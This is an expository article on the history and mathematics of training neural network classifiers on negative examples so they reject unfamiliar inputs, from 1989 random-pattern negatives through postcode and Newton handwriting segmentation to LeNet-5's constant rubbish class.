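# Training neural networks on negative examples to reject unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

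## Why a classifier gives a confident answer to an input of no class

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign an image of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and most of them learn only from examples of their classes, but in use they also receive inputs that belong to none of these classes. A machine that reads postcodes also gets letters, smudges and halves of digits, and a network trained only on digits will often label such an input as one of the digits with high confidence. Since 1989 researchers have tried to prevent this by adding negative examples to the training set, meaning inputs that belong to none of the classes and that the network learns to reject. In the 1990s they called this method negative training. It began in handwriting recognition and later spread to image classification,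 defences against deliberately altered inputs, and language models. A designer can collect only some of the inputs that a network should reject, so the method's value depends on whether training on those makes the network reject others it has not seen, including ones that an attacker chooses.

### How a network arrives at a confidence

A feedforward network computes its answer in a single pass through a stack of layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. In the 1990s this function was usually a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Later networks mostly use the ReLU, which changes negative sums to zero and leaves the others unchanged, or a close variant. Each later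 layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer has one output for each class. Training makes many small changes to the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from their targets.

The raw outputs, or logits, can take any value. The softmax function turns $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into $K$ positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

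Engineers treat $p_k$ as an estimate of the probability that the input belongs to class $k$, and the largest $p_k$ as the network's confidence. The usual loss for an example of class $y$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which falls towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1.

A softmax over $K$ valid classes outputs $K$ numbers that add up to 1 whatever the input is. It therefore cannot return "none of these", as Dhamija, Günther and Boult observed in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018). Its least committed answer is an even split of $1/K$ for each class. If every strange input produced an even split, a user could reject these inputs by setting a threshold on the largest number, but in practice the split is often far from even.

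### Class regions with no outer edge

A unit that computes a weighted sum divides the input space in two with a hyperplane, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. The unit's output is high on one side of the hyperplane and stays high however far out the input lies. In *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Vasconcelos (1995) explained that training places hyperplanes between the classes, where they reduce the loss, but the training data doesn't require any around the classes. Each class therefore gets a region with a border towards its neighbours and none on the far side, as the thesis showed with plots of two-dimensional problems.

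A classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the training examples of a left-hand class cluster around −1 and those of a right-hand class around +1, and that for an input $x$ the trained network outputs $x$ for the right-hand class and $-x$ for the left-hand class. The softmax then gives the right-hand class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. This is 0.5 at $x=0$, halfway between the classes, and 0.88 at $x=1$, in the middle of the right-hand examples. At $x=5$ it is 0.99995, although there may be no training example anywhere near 5. Confidence keeps rising because it depends only on the distance from the border between the classes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general version of this for ReLU networks.

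Gori and Scarselli (1998) proved in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?* that a sigmoid network can form closed regions only if it has more hidden units (units between the input and output layers) than inputs. Even then, checking whether a given network has closed regions is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast method that works for every network. Gori and Scarselli concluded that such networks were unfit for any task that needs reliable rejection. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a worst-case result, but a designer still cannot assume that adding units has closed the regions.

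According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), the softmax confidence of modern networks also nears its maximum a short way from the border between classes, and beyond that point it carries little information about how far the input is from the border. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

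Open regions probably explain only part of the failure. Pixel values are bounded, so no image can lie arbitrarily far from the familiar ones. An unfamiliar image can also land among the familiar ones once the network has reduced it to a few features. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with only two features before the output layer so that they could plot them. They then fed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Many of these characters fell among the digits in the plot, and most received a high softmax score for some digit. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites work from 2021 for the view that this overlap is a more important cause of failure than extrapolation into empty regions. If that is right, bounding the region assigned to each class would leave much of the problem unsolved, because the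 network has already discarded the information that distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous because it could be either digit. A letter Q is unfamiliar to a digit classifier, and no digit is the right answer. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call rejecting the first kind of input ambiguity rejection and rejecting the second kind novelty rejection. More training data does not always resolve ambiguity, since the classes may overlap or the model may be too simple to separate them. Unfamiliar inputs can come from situations missing from the training set, broken sensors, gradual change in the world, or someone trying to mislead the classifier.

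C. K. Chow devised the optimal rule for rejecting ambiguous inputs and analysed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a rejection a loss of $c$ and a right answer a loss of 0. Answering with the most probable class then has an expected loss of $1 - p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of that class given the input. The system should reject when this exceeds $c$, which happens when $p_{\max}$ is below $1-c$. If the loss from a rejection is a fifth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 0.8. This rule is the theoretical basis for confidence thresholds, and it assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes.

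Detecting an unfamiliar input requires a different quantity from the one Chow's rule uses. *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) uses measurements from one fresh and one worn catalyst, with none from the stages in between. It applies Chow's rule and a second rule that rejects an input $x$ when the density of the data at $x$, summed over all known classes, falls below a threshold.

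In the one-dimensional example, suppose the two classes are equally common and follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 and +1. The true probability of the right-hand class is then exactly $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, the same as the network's softmax output. The network's high confidence at $x=5$ is therefore correct if the input must come from one of the two classes. But inputs near 5 are about 3,400 times rarer than inputs near 1, and the softmax output does not show this.

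| Input $x$ | Confidence | Chow's rule, threshold 0.8 | Density | Density rule, threshold 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | reject | 0.24 | accept |
| 1 | 0.88 | accept | 0.23 | accept |
| 5 | 0.99995 | accept | 0.00007 | reject |

A confidence threshold is still useful. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson (1992) ran a digit reader at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology over 2,100 handwritten forms. With no rejection, 94% of its answers were right. When they rejected the 15% of answers with the lowest winning output, accuracy on the rest rose to 98%. Rejecting half raised accuracy only to 99.2%.

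The forms also produced inputs that were not digits. In one case, the step that cuts a field into characters split a 4 in two, and the classifier read the pieces as a 6 and a 1. In another, it left a 5 and a 6 joined, and the classifier read them as a 7. Garris and Wilson trained a second network to detect errors from all ten of the classifier's outputs, but it did no better than the threshold. They suggested that an effective rejection network would need information that had not already gone through the classifier.

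Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, trained a softmax network on three classes of points in a plane. With a threshold of 0.9, the network rejected points near the boundaries between classes but accepted wide areas that held no data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a broader criticism of current methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data and usually belong to a class that the network never learned. Methods that rely on the logits test whether a prediction is unconfident, not whether the input is unfamiliar. The two coincide often enough for reasonable benchmark results, but these methods make irreducible errors when a familiar input gets an unconfident prediction or an unfamiliar input gets a confident one.

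### Units that respond only near a centre

One way to close the class regions is to change the units. A radial basis function (RBF) unit has a centre $c$ and computes

$$\phi(x) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - c \rVert^2}$$

which equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction, faster if $\gamma$ is larger. Put one such unit at −1 and another at +1, set $\gamma = 1$, and multiply each by 3 to get the logits of the two classes. At $x=1$ the softmax gives the right-hand class 0.95. At $x=5$ both logits are practically zero and the softmax gives each class 0.5, so that any sensible threshold rejects the input. Hein and colleagues proved that this holds for RBF networks in general. Beyond a distance that one can calculate from the weights and $\gamma$, all class probabilities lie within a chosen margin of $1/K$. For the network just described and a margin of 0.01, their formula gives a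 distance of 2.4 from the nearest centre.

In a deep network, the RBF units usually sit in the last layer and measure distance between features, so the overlap seen with the Devanagari characters can make them fail too. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs that should be rejected may map to an accepted part of the feature space, and they propose negative examples as a supplement to handle these inputs.

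### Training targets for negative examples

A designer can add negative examples to the training data and leave the network's ordinary units unchanged. The designer then has to choose a target output for those examples, and researchers have used three different targets.

A rejection class is an extra output, number $K+1$, that stands for "none of the valid classes". A negative example $x$ becomes an ordinary training example with the label $K+1$, and its loss is

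$$L(x) = -\log p_{K+1}(x)$$

The system rejects an input when the extra output is the largest.

Another target is to have all outputs near zero. This needs outputs that do not have to add up to 1, such as a separate sigmoid $y_k$ for each class, and the loss is typically the squared error:

$$L(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k(x)^2$$

Yaeger, Lyon and Webb (1996), in *Effective Training of a Neural Network Character Classifier for Word Recognition*, used this target in the handwriting recogniser of Apple's Newton handheld computer. Their negative examples were groups of pen strokes that did not form a character.

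The uniform target keeps the softmax and its $K$ outputs, and asks for the even split:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)$$

Dhamija and colleagues, who trained with this loss, proved that it is smallest when every $p_k$ equals $1/K$. With ten classes, the minimum loss is 2.30, while a network that gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest evenly has a loss of 6.12. Hein and colleagues instead penalised the largest $\log p_k$, which is also smallest when every $p_k$ equals $1/K$. Penalising confidence on stand-in outliers is still widely used, according to *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026).

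With zero or uniform targets, the system still rejects an input when its highest output falls below a threshold. Negative training with these targets is meant to make the threshold work for unfamiliar inputs as well as ambiguous ones. Dhamija and colleagues objected to the rejection class because it forces the network to group all negatives in one region of feature space, even though they may have little in common and some may closely resemble a valid class.

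The loss acts only on the negatives in the training set, whichever target the designer picks. If inputs lie on a line, two groups of negatives may be enough, one on each side of the data. But a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 dimensions, and negatives can lie in any direction from the data. Habib Zadeh and colleagues remark that the set of all negatives is so vast that it is often impossible to provide a training set that spans it. The coverage problem is that any finite set of negatives represents only part of the space of inputs that the network should reject.

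### Two measures of detection

Researchers test a detector by giving it a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and comparing its scores for the two groups. The most common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a measure of how well a model's uncertainty scores separate the groups. It is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Another measure, the FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

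Suppose a classifier gives 18 familiar inputs a confidence of 0.99, one 0.80 and one 0.60, and gives five unfamiliar inputs confidences of 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.995. The familiar input has the higher confidence in 77 of the 100 possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar input (20 + 20 + 19 + 18 + 0), so the AUROC is 0.77. A threshold of 0.80 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five unfamiliar inputs, so the FPR95 is 40%.

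Both figures depend on which unfamiliar inputs the tester collected. They also describe the whole group, but an attacker needs only the one input that scores 0.995.

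## 1989 to 1992: random patterns as negative examples

A rubbish input is one that a person would place in none of the valid classes. Someone who has a network's weights can use a computer to search for rubbish inputs with high scores. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed a search of this kind at the GMD, the German national research centre for computer science. They called it inversion and presented it as a tool for examining trained networks. According to Vasconcelos, they also said that a trained network can accept completely random patterns as confidently as the best examples of its classes, and that training it to reject negative examples should make this less likely.

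### Changing the input instead of the weights

Backpropagation, the standard way to train these networks, has two passes. The forward pass computes the outputs. The backward pass works back through the layers from the output errors to find how much the total error would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Inversion runs the same two passes on a trained network, but it continues the backward pass to the input layer and changes the input instead of the weights.

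To find a pattern that a digit reader accepts as an 8, in Vasconcelos's description, the program

1. freezes the weights and sets the target outputs $t_k$ to 1 for the 8 and 0 for every other digit;
2. fills the image with a random pattern and computes the outputs $y_k$;
3. measures the error between targets and outputs;
4. changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the error;
5. computes the outputs again and repeats until the error falls below a small tolerance.

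The error is the sum of the squared differences:

$$E = \sum_{k} (t_k - y_k)^2$$

The simplest change to a pixel $x_i$ would be to subtract $\eta\, \partial E/\partial x_i$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. But repeated steps can push a pixel beyond black or white, to a value that no image contains. The program therefore treats each pixel as the output of a sigmoid and works with the number $u_i$ that would have produced it, which it gets from the inverse of the sigmoid:

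$$u_i = \ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$$

Gradient descent acts on $u_i$, which can take any value, and the sigmoid turns the result back into a pixel between 0 and 1:

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i}\,x_i(1-x_i), \qquad x_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u_i}}$$

The factor $x_i(1-x_i)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. It shrinks as a pixel nears 0 or 1, so the pixel can approach either limit but never cross it.

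A small example network has three pixels and one sigmoid output, with weights 4, −4 and 0. The pixels start at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives an output of 0.5, and the target is 1. For the first pixel, $\partial E/\partial x_1$ is −1, so a direct step with $\eta = 1$ would take it to 1.5. If the step is applied instead to $u_1$, the pixel's inverse sigmoid, $u_1$ goes from 0 to 0.25 and the pixel to 0.56. The second pixel falls to 0.44, and the output rises to 0.62. If the program takes small steps and stops once the error is below 0.01, the first two pixels end near 0.77 and 0.23. The third stays at 0.9 because its weight is zero, so it does not affect the error.

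The same thing happens in a real network, on a larger scale. The search changes a pixel only as far as the output depends on it, and it stops at the first pattern that is good enough. The error doesn't measure whether a pattern looks like an 8. Much of the random start can therefore remain in the result, and a different start gives a different result, as Linden and Kindermann noted. The University of Stuttgart's *The Algorithm* (1995), from the manual of the neural network simulator SNNS, describes a version that begins with the same value in every input unit. This removes the noise of a random start but doesn't make the search favor patterns that look like digits.

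Vasconcelos inverted networks trained on machine-printed and on handwritten digits, both taken from postcodes on British mail. The search started from random patterns with varying proportions of "on" pixels. For each digit from 0 to 9, it found a badly deformed pattern that the network accepted.

One suspected cause was that the images coded blank pixels as 0. During training, the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so a blank pixel left its weights unchanged. The network might therefore have learned too little from the blank parts of each digit. Vasconcelos coded blank pixels as −1 instead, which required a slightly different inverse function, and inverted the networks again. The new patterns were no easier to recognise. This was a judgement by eye on a small number of patterns, but it fits the explanation favoured in the thesis, that training leaves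 the class regions open on their outer side.

### Lee's comparison of three classifiers

Inversion shows that accepted rubbish inputs exist, but not whether the cause is digit recognition in general or this kind of network. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition Using K Nearest-Neighbor, Radial-Basis Function, and Backpropagation Neural Networks*, Lee (1991) compared three classifiers on a large database of handwritten digits. The first, $k$ nearest neighbours, stores the training examples and gives a new input the most common class among the $k$ stored examples closest to it. The other two were an RBF network and a multilayer network trained by backpropagation.

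All three classifiers had similarly low error rates on digits. The backpropagation network needed the least memory and classified fastest, but it took longest to train and could give what Lee called "false positive" classifications when the input was not a digit. The RBF network gave a more useful measure of confidence for rejecting ambiguous inputs. Vasconcelos reports that in Lee's study the nearest-neighbour and RBF classifiers readily rejected random shapes, while the backpropagation network could accept them with high confidence.

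A rough calculation shows why distance works so well here. A black-and-white image of the size Vasconcelos used, 16 by 24 pixels, has 384 pixels. If each pixel of a random pattern is on with probability one half, the pattern differs from any given stored digit in about 192 pixels, and fewer than one pattern in 100,000 differs from it in under 150. Two unrelated digits that each cover a quarter of the image, and overlap only by chance, differ in about 144. A new digit should be much closer than that to at least one stored example of its own class. A threshold on the distance to the nearest example, which the backpropagation network does not compute, will therefore reject nearly every random pattern but few digits.

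Lee's result also means that accuracy on digits does not predict behaviour on other inputs. An engineer choosing among the three by error rate, memory and speed would have had good reason to pick the one that was worst at rejecting non-digits.

### Random patterns as negatives

According to Vasconcelos, Linden and Kindermann's remedy was to train the network on random patterns from across the input space as negative examples. The thesis describes one version that uses a rejection class and another that sets a low target on every output.

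There was good reason to expect this to work, because training on digits alone doesn't penalize a network for leaving its class regions open. When negative examples are added outside the digits, a class region that covers them increases the loss, so training pulls the border in. Vasconcelos showed this effect on a problem with two inputs and two classes. With a ring of carefully placed negative points around the classes, the network closed the regions it had previously left open.

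A program can also generate new random patterns throughout training, and nobody has to check them, since practically none will look like a digit. The hope, as Vasconcelos puts it, was that the random examples would act as "attractors", so that the network would be more likely to assign another random pattern to the rejection class than to a valid one.

This hope concerns other random patterns. Whether it extends to letters or smudges depends on what the network learns from the negatives, and it may learn only to count pixels. If digits cover about a quarter of a 384-pixel image, they have around 96 pixels on, while a random pattern has around 192 and hardly ever fewer than 150. A single unit that counts the "on" pixels could therefore separate the digits from almost all of the negatives. A network that learned only this rule would have a very low training loss but would still accept most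 letters, because letters cover about as much of the image as digits do. Varying the density of the random patterns would remove this shortcut. However, the negatives would still be scattered dots, while letters and smudges are connected strokes, and a network could learn that difference instead.

Inverted patterns pose another difficulty because inversion uses the network's weights to find an input that the network accepts, while random patterns are generated without regard to the network. Even if a network rejected every random pattern in a large test, inversion could still find an accepted pattern that random sampling would almost never produce. Vasconcelos later tested this by inverting networks trained on negative examples.

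Inverted patterns can become training examples. Linden (1992), in *Re: Network Inversion*, a post to a Usenet newsgroup on neural networks, recalled that the 1989 paper had pointed out how easily inversion generates counterexamples. These lie very close to the class boundaries, as expected from a search that stops as soon as the output is near its target. A person can label them correctly and add them to the training set, and retraining then moves the boundary.

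Each such counterexample is a mistake the network makes, whereas the network may already reject a random pattern. But counterexamples take more work. A person has to check every one, because some may be acceptable digits, and the search has to start again after each round of retraining because the network has changed. Linden reports that Hwang and colleagues used inversion in 1990 as the basis for query learning, which obtains labels for examples near the learner's own boundaries.

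Vasconcelos describes the 1989 proposal as training on random negatives, while Linden describes it as training on counterexamples found by inversion. The paper may well have suggested both. Neither reports how well Linden and Kindermann's retrained network rejected new patterns, so there is better evidence that they identified the problem than that they solved it.

### The dog-paw test

Smieja and Mühlenbein, who also worked at the GMD, proposed the same training method again in *Reflective modular neural network systems*, a technical report of February 1992. They explained the problem with a thought experiment, which Vasconcelos summarises. A system reads handwritten digits from a drawing board and recognises them very well. While it is unattended, a dog puts its paw on the board. The system ought to reject the input, but the output of many networks of the time would have been unpredictable.

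The dog-paw test is harder than a test with random patterns because the network would have to reject a kind of input absent from its training set. A paw would probably leave a few solid patches on the board, which look little like either random dots or a digit, and a designer is unlikely to think of paw prints when collecting negatives. The test is only hypothetical, so it gives no evidence that negative training teaches a network to reject such inputs.

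For Smieja and Mühlenbein, negative training was one part of a larger design with several networks. Smieja (1993), in *Rejection of incorrect answers from a neural net classifier*, gives a reason for wanting more than one. On a real classification problem, the error among the accepted answers fell exponentially with the share of inputs rejected, roughly as

$$e(r) = e_0\, e^{-kr}$$

where $r$ is the share rejected, $e_0$ is the error with no rejection and $k$ is a constant. If rejecting 10% of inputs halves the error, rejecting 20% leaves a quarter of it, and some error remains at any practical rate. Meanwhile the trade-off between good and bad answers rejected grew roughly linearly with the rejection rate. The curve is not universal. An exponential through Garris and Wilson's error rates with no rejection and with 15% rejected predicts about 0.15% errors with half the inputs rejected, and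 they measured 0.8%.

Smieja proposed removing the remaining errors with a modular system of networks working in parallel. *The pandemonium system of reflective agents* (Smieja, 1996) developed this into a set of agents, each with its own backpropagation network, that automatically divide the input space among themselves. The tests included character recognition and the separation of two interlocking spirals. Presumably this division works only if each network can recognise inputs outside its own part. That would give negative examples a second use, since inputs that belong to one network could serve as negative examples for another.

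### Who was first

Inversion is older than the 1989 paper. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, used it to make a small network spell. The network had learned to pronounce seven three-letter words, such as "can", "war" and "was", one letter at a time. Williams froze the weights, set a sound as the target and adjusted the letters, typically for 50 steps. The vowel was often ambiguous at first, but the next sound always led the search to the correct one. Williams also observed that finding an input for given weights and finding weights for given inputs are two forms of the same mathematical problem, and that both usually have many solutions. The paper treats having many solutions as a question of how to choose a good spelling, and does not discuss meaningless inputs or rejection.

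Linden said that Williams's paper was the earliest he had found on inversion, and that later groups, including his own, had arrived at the idea independently. The GMD still got some of the credit, since an SNNS source file calls the procedure the "Kindermann/Linden-inversion-method".

Vasconcelos states that Linden and Kindermann introduced negative training, that Smieja and Mühlenbein investigated it next, and that Bromley and Denker applied it again in 1993. A poster by Suddarth and Bourrely, *A Back-Propagation Associative Memory for Both Positive and Negative Learning*, may have a competing claim. It comes from the same 1989 conference as the inversion paper, and Linden's bibliography lists it with the keyword "negative training". An associative memory retrieves stored patterns, so the negatives in the title may have been associations to avoid rather than inputs to reject. Unless the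 poster described teaching a classifier to reject inputs, the thesis's attribution to Linden and Kindermann stands. By 1995 the name was common enough that Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset wrote of the "so-called 'negative training' approach" in *Efficient detection of spurious inputs for improving the robustness of MLP networks*.

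## 1993 to 1998: negative examples taken from the system's own errors

The random patterns of 1989 were easy to generate but did not resemble the inputs a working machine receives. A machine that reads whole postcodes or words produces more relevant negative examples itself, because it has to separate the characters before it can recognise them, and a cut in the wrong place creates an image that is not a character. In the 1990s several groups trained their networks on such images, and the builders of face detectors trained theirs on false alarms, which were images the detector had mistaken for faces.

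### Wrong cuts in a postcode

Segmentation means separating characters. *Image Segmentation and Recognition* (Denker and Burges, 1992), a report from AT&T Bell Laboratories, uses a handwritten American postcode, 35133, to show why this is hard. The top bar of the 5 is detached from the rest of the digit and touches the 1 that follows. The bar makes the 1 look like a 7, so the code can be read as 35733.

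A program cannot be sure of the right cuts until it has recognised the digits, and it cannot recognise the digits until it has cut them out. The Bell Labs system therefore made more cuts than it needed and chose among them later:

1. It cut the image into narrow cells, seven in this example.
2. It joined neighbouring cells into segments that might each hold one digit. There were 11 of these.
3. A neural network gave each segment a score for each of the ten digits.
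4. The system looked for the sequence of segments, and the digit for each, with the best combined score.

*Shortest Path Segmentation* (1993), also from Bell Labs, treats the last step as a search for the shortest path through a graph of candidate segments. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes this kind of deliberate over-cutting as the standard technique. As a result, the network has to process more than whole digits. A five-digit postcode needs only five of the 11 segments, and many of the others are fragments of digits or pieces of two digits joined together.

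Denker and Burges found that a very good reader of single digits was a poor basis for this system, and they traced the problem to the softmax. The readings 35133 and 35733 differ in whether the bar belongs to the 5 or to the digit after it. The bar and the 1 together make a good 7, so the only sign of a mistake in 35733 is that the 5 has lost its top. But a softmax over ten digits has no output for "none of these". If the topless shape is a digit at all, it is almost certainly a 5, so the softmax still gives 5 a high probability.

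For example, suppose the complete 5 gets a raw score of 100 for "5" and 1 for all other digits together, and the topless 5 gets 10 and 0.1. The softmax gives both a probability of 0.99 for "5", so the tenfold difference in raw score disappears. Denker and Burges kept that difference by multiplying the raw scores along each path and dividing only at the end, by the total over all paths. If the 1 on its own scores 50 and the false 7 scores 100, the right reading scores 100 × 50 = 5,000 and the wrong one 10 × 100 = 1,000. If these are the only two paths, the right reading gets a probability of 5,000 / 6,000, or about 0.83.

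Denker and Burges also trained the network through this calculation, to raise the probability of the correct postcode. Since the probabilities of all readings add up to 1, this lowers the scores of segments that occur only in wrong readings. Wrong cuts therefore serve as negative examples without being labelled. In the 35133 image, one of the strongest corrections was against reading the bar and the 1 as a 7. That correction would do harm by itself, because the segment looks like a 7. They relied on genuine 7s in other images to counteract it, so that the score for such a shape would settle somewhat below certainty.

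Labelling the wrong cuts by hand would have been slow, and what the labels should be is unclear. The right half of a 4 may look exactly like a 1, and the right half of an 8 like a 3. LeCun and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to train on whole strings, whose correct answers are known.

Denker and Burges had about 11,000 images of postcodes that the US Postal Service's own machines had failed to read. They compared the new system with their previous one on 1,000 of these, with the thresholds set so that each read 600 correctly. The old system misread 18 and the new one 14. Both made 11 of the same errors, leaving seven that only the old system made and three that only the new one made. If the two systems were equally accurate, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about one time in six. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the new system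 was better, and it does not separate the effect of the wrong cuts from that of the other changes in training.

Bromley and Denker (1993) aimed to improve rejection rather than the recognition of clean digits. Their four-page note, *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, appeared in the journal *Neural Computation*.

### Stroke groups in the Newton

Apple's Newton had an easier segmentation problem than a postcode reader, because it recorded the movement of a pen and accepted only hand-printed text. Its software assumed that each stroke belonged to a single character, so it only had to group strokes into characters.

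That still left plenty of wrong groups. *On-Line Hand-Printing Recognition with Neural Networks* (Lyon and Yaeger, 1996) gives the example of "dog", written with a "d" made from a round stroke and an upright one. Those two strokes could also be a "c" and an "l", which would make the word "clog". The round stroke alone is therefore a good example of "c" if the writer meant "clog", but a wrong group if the writer meant "dog". A network trained only on characters might read the word as "%g", because the "d" and the "o" together form two circles with a line between them.

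The engineers obtained their negatives by running the segmentation program on whole words and sentences during training. They used the correct text to identify the valid groups and treated the rest as negatives. Lyon and Yaeger point out that a collection of labelled single characters cannot supply these negatives.

The target for a wrong group was zero on every output. Lyon and Yaeger considered a rejection class instead but had no use for its output. The search needed only low scores for the wrong groups. They also wanted to control the strength of the negatives separately from that of the characters, and they did this with two settings:

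- The negative training factor, usually between 0.2 and 0.5, scaled down the correction that each negative made to the weights.
- The negative training probability, usually between 0.05 and 0.3, was the chance that the program would use a given negative at all on one pass through the data.

Multiplied together, these reduce the influence of a negative to between 1% and 15% of full strength. Most of the negatives were skipped to save time, since there were more wrong groups than right ones, and because some characters, such as "I", "l", "1", "o", "O" and "0", look the same as pieces of other characters. At full strength, the negatives would have pushed the outputs for these characters too low.

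A short calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose that a share $p$ of the upright strokes in the training data are the letter "l", that the rest are pieces of other letters, and that the network cannot tell them apart. If negatives have a weight of $\lambda$ relative to characters, the average squared error of the "l" output $y$ is

$$p(1-y)^2 + \lambda(1-p)y^2$$

which is smallest at

$$y = \frac{p}{p + \lambda(1-p)}$$

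If one upright stroke in five is an "l", training on negative examples at full strength ($\lambda = 1$) gives an output of 0.2 for "l", and the search will rarely choose it. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the output is 0.71, but the network also gives 0.71 to the upright stroke of a "d", and the rest of the system has to use the context to tell them apart.

Yaeger and colleagues give a typical training schedule of 130 passes in four phases, in which the probability of training on a given negative example rises from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.18 and finally 0.3. On average, the program would use each negative about 22 times, more than four fifths of them in the last 80 passes. Over the same phases, the probability of training on a character that the network already classifies correctly rises from 10% to 100%, so the early passes train it mainly on characters it still gets wrong.

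Negative training made the network slightly worse at recognising single characters but much better as part of the word reader. A test on single characters contains no wrong groups, so negative training can only hurt the results, by lowering the outputs for characters that resemble fragments. The word reader compares whole paths, and one overconfident score for a wrong group can make it choose the wrong path.

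Suppose that without negative training the network gives 0.9 to each letter of "dog" and 0.9 to the false percent sign. The path "dog" then scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 and "%g" scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the wrong reading wins because it has fewer scores to multiply. Now suppose negative training cuts the percent sign to 0.1, but also cuts the "d" to 0.85 and the "o", which looks like a fragment, to 0.7. "Dog" now scores 0.54 and "%g" scores 0.09, so the system chooses the right word even though two of its letters score lower than before.

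In *Neural networks provide robust character recognition for Newton PDAs*, Yaeger describes how low outputs for wrong groups made those groups less likely to enter the best path. Low outputs also saved time, which mattered on a handheld computer. When every output for a group was practically zero, the network produced no candidate character for the search to follow up.

None of the three Newton papers gives a figure for the gain from negative training. The 30% reduction in word errors that they report came from another technique, which reduced how strongly training on real characters pushed the outputs for the wrong classes towards zero. The conditions were unusually favourable for negative training. The same program produced the wrong groups in training and in use, so a new wrong group was usually of a familiar kind. Success under these conditions is evidence that a network can learn to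 reject new negatives from a source it has trained on, but little evidence that it would reject inputs from other sources, such as a dog's paw on the screen.

### A constant rubbish class

LeCun and colleagues trained their digit network, LeNet-5, with a loss that includes a rubbish class that needs no negative examples. The output layer of LeNet-5 computes distances instead of weighted sums. The earlier layers reduce the image to 84 features, and each digit has a fixed code of 84 numbers. The penalty $y_i$ for digit $i$ is the squared distance between the features and that digit's code, so a low penalty means a good match.

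The simplest loss for an image of digit $d$ is its penalty $y_d$. This draws the features towards the right code but does nothing to keep them away from the wrong ones. To make the classes compete, one can turn the penalties into probabilities. Each digit gets a weight of $e^{-y_i}$, and rubbish gets a weight of $e^{-j}$, where $j$ is a positive constant that is the same for every image. Dividing by the total gives

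$$p_d = \frac{e^{-y_d}}{e^{-j} + \sum_i e^{-y_i}}, \qquad p_{\text{rubbish}} = \frac{e^{-j}}{e^{-j} + \sum_i e^{-y_i}}$$

and the negative logarithm of $p_d$ is the loss:

$$L = y_d + \log\Big(e^{-j} + \sum_i e^{-y_i}\Big)$$

If two classes have penalties of 2 and 10 and $j$ is 5, the classes have weights of 0.135 and 0.00005, and rubbish has a weight of 0.0067. The first class then gets a probability of 0.95 and rubbish about 0.05. If the penalties are 30 and 32, both classes have weights below $10^{-12}$, while rubbish still has 0.0067, so its probability is practically 1. Without the constant, the class with a penalty of 30 would get a probability of 0.88, only because the other class fits even worse.

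The constant also changes what the network learns from ordinary digits. Suppose the correct class has a penalty of 30 and the wrong one 32. Without the constant, the loss is only 0.13, and training can lower it further just by moving the features away from the wrong code. With the constant, the loss is about 25, and almost the only way to reduce it is to move the features closer to the correct code. Training therefore moves digits near their codes, so a large distance from every code becomes a sign of rubbish.

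Denker and Burges had used a similar device in 1992, a junk unit with its output fixed at −0.8 on a scale where ordinary outputs ran from −1 to +1. They added it because an image might not be a postcode at all, and found that it also gave the other outputs an absolute scale, since each could be compared with junk as well as with the other digits. They warned that a long image can be cut into junk in many ways, and that counting all of them towards the total reduces the probability of a correct reading.

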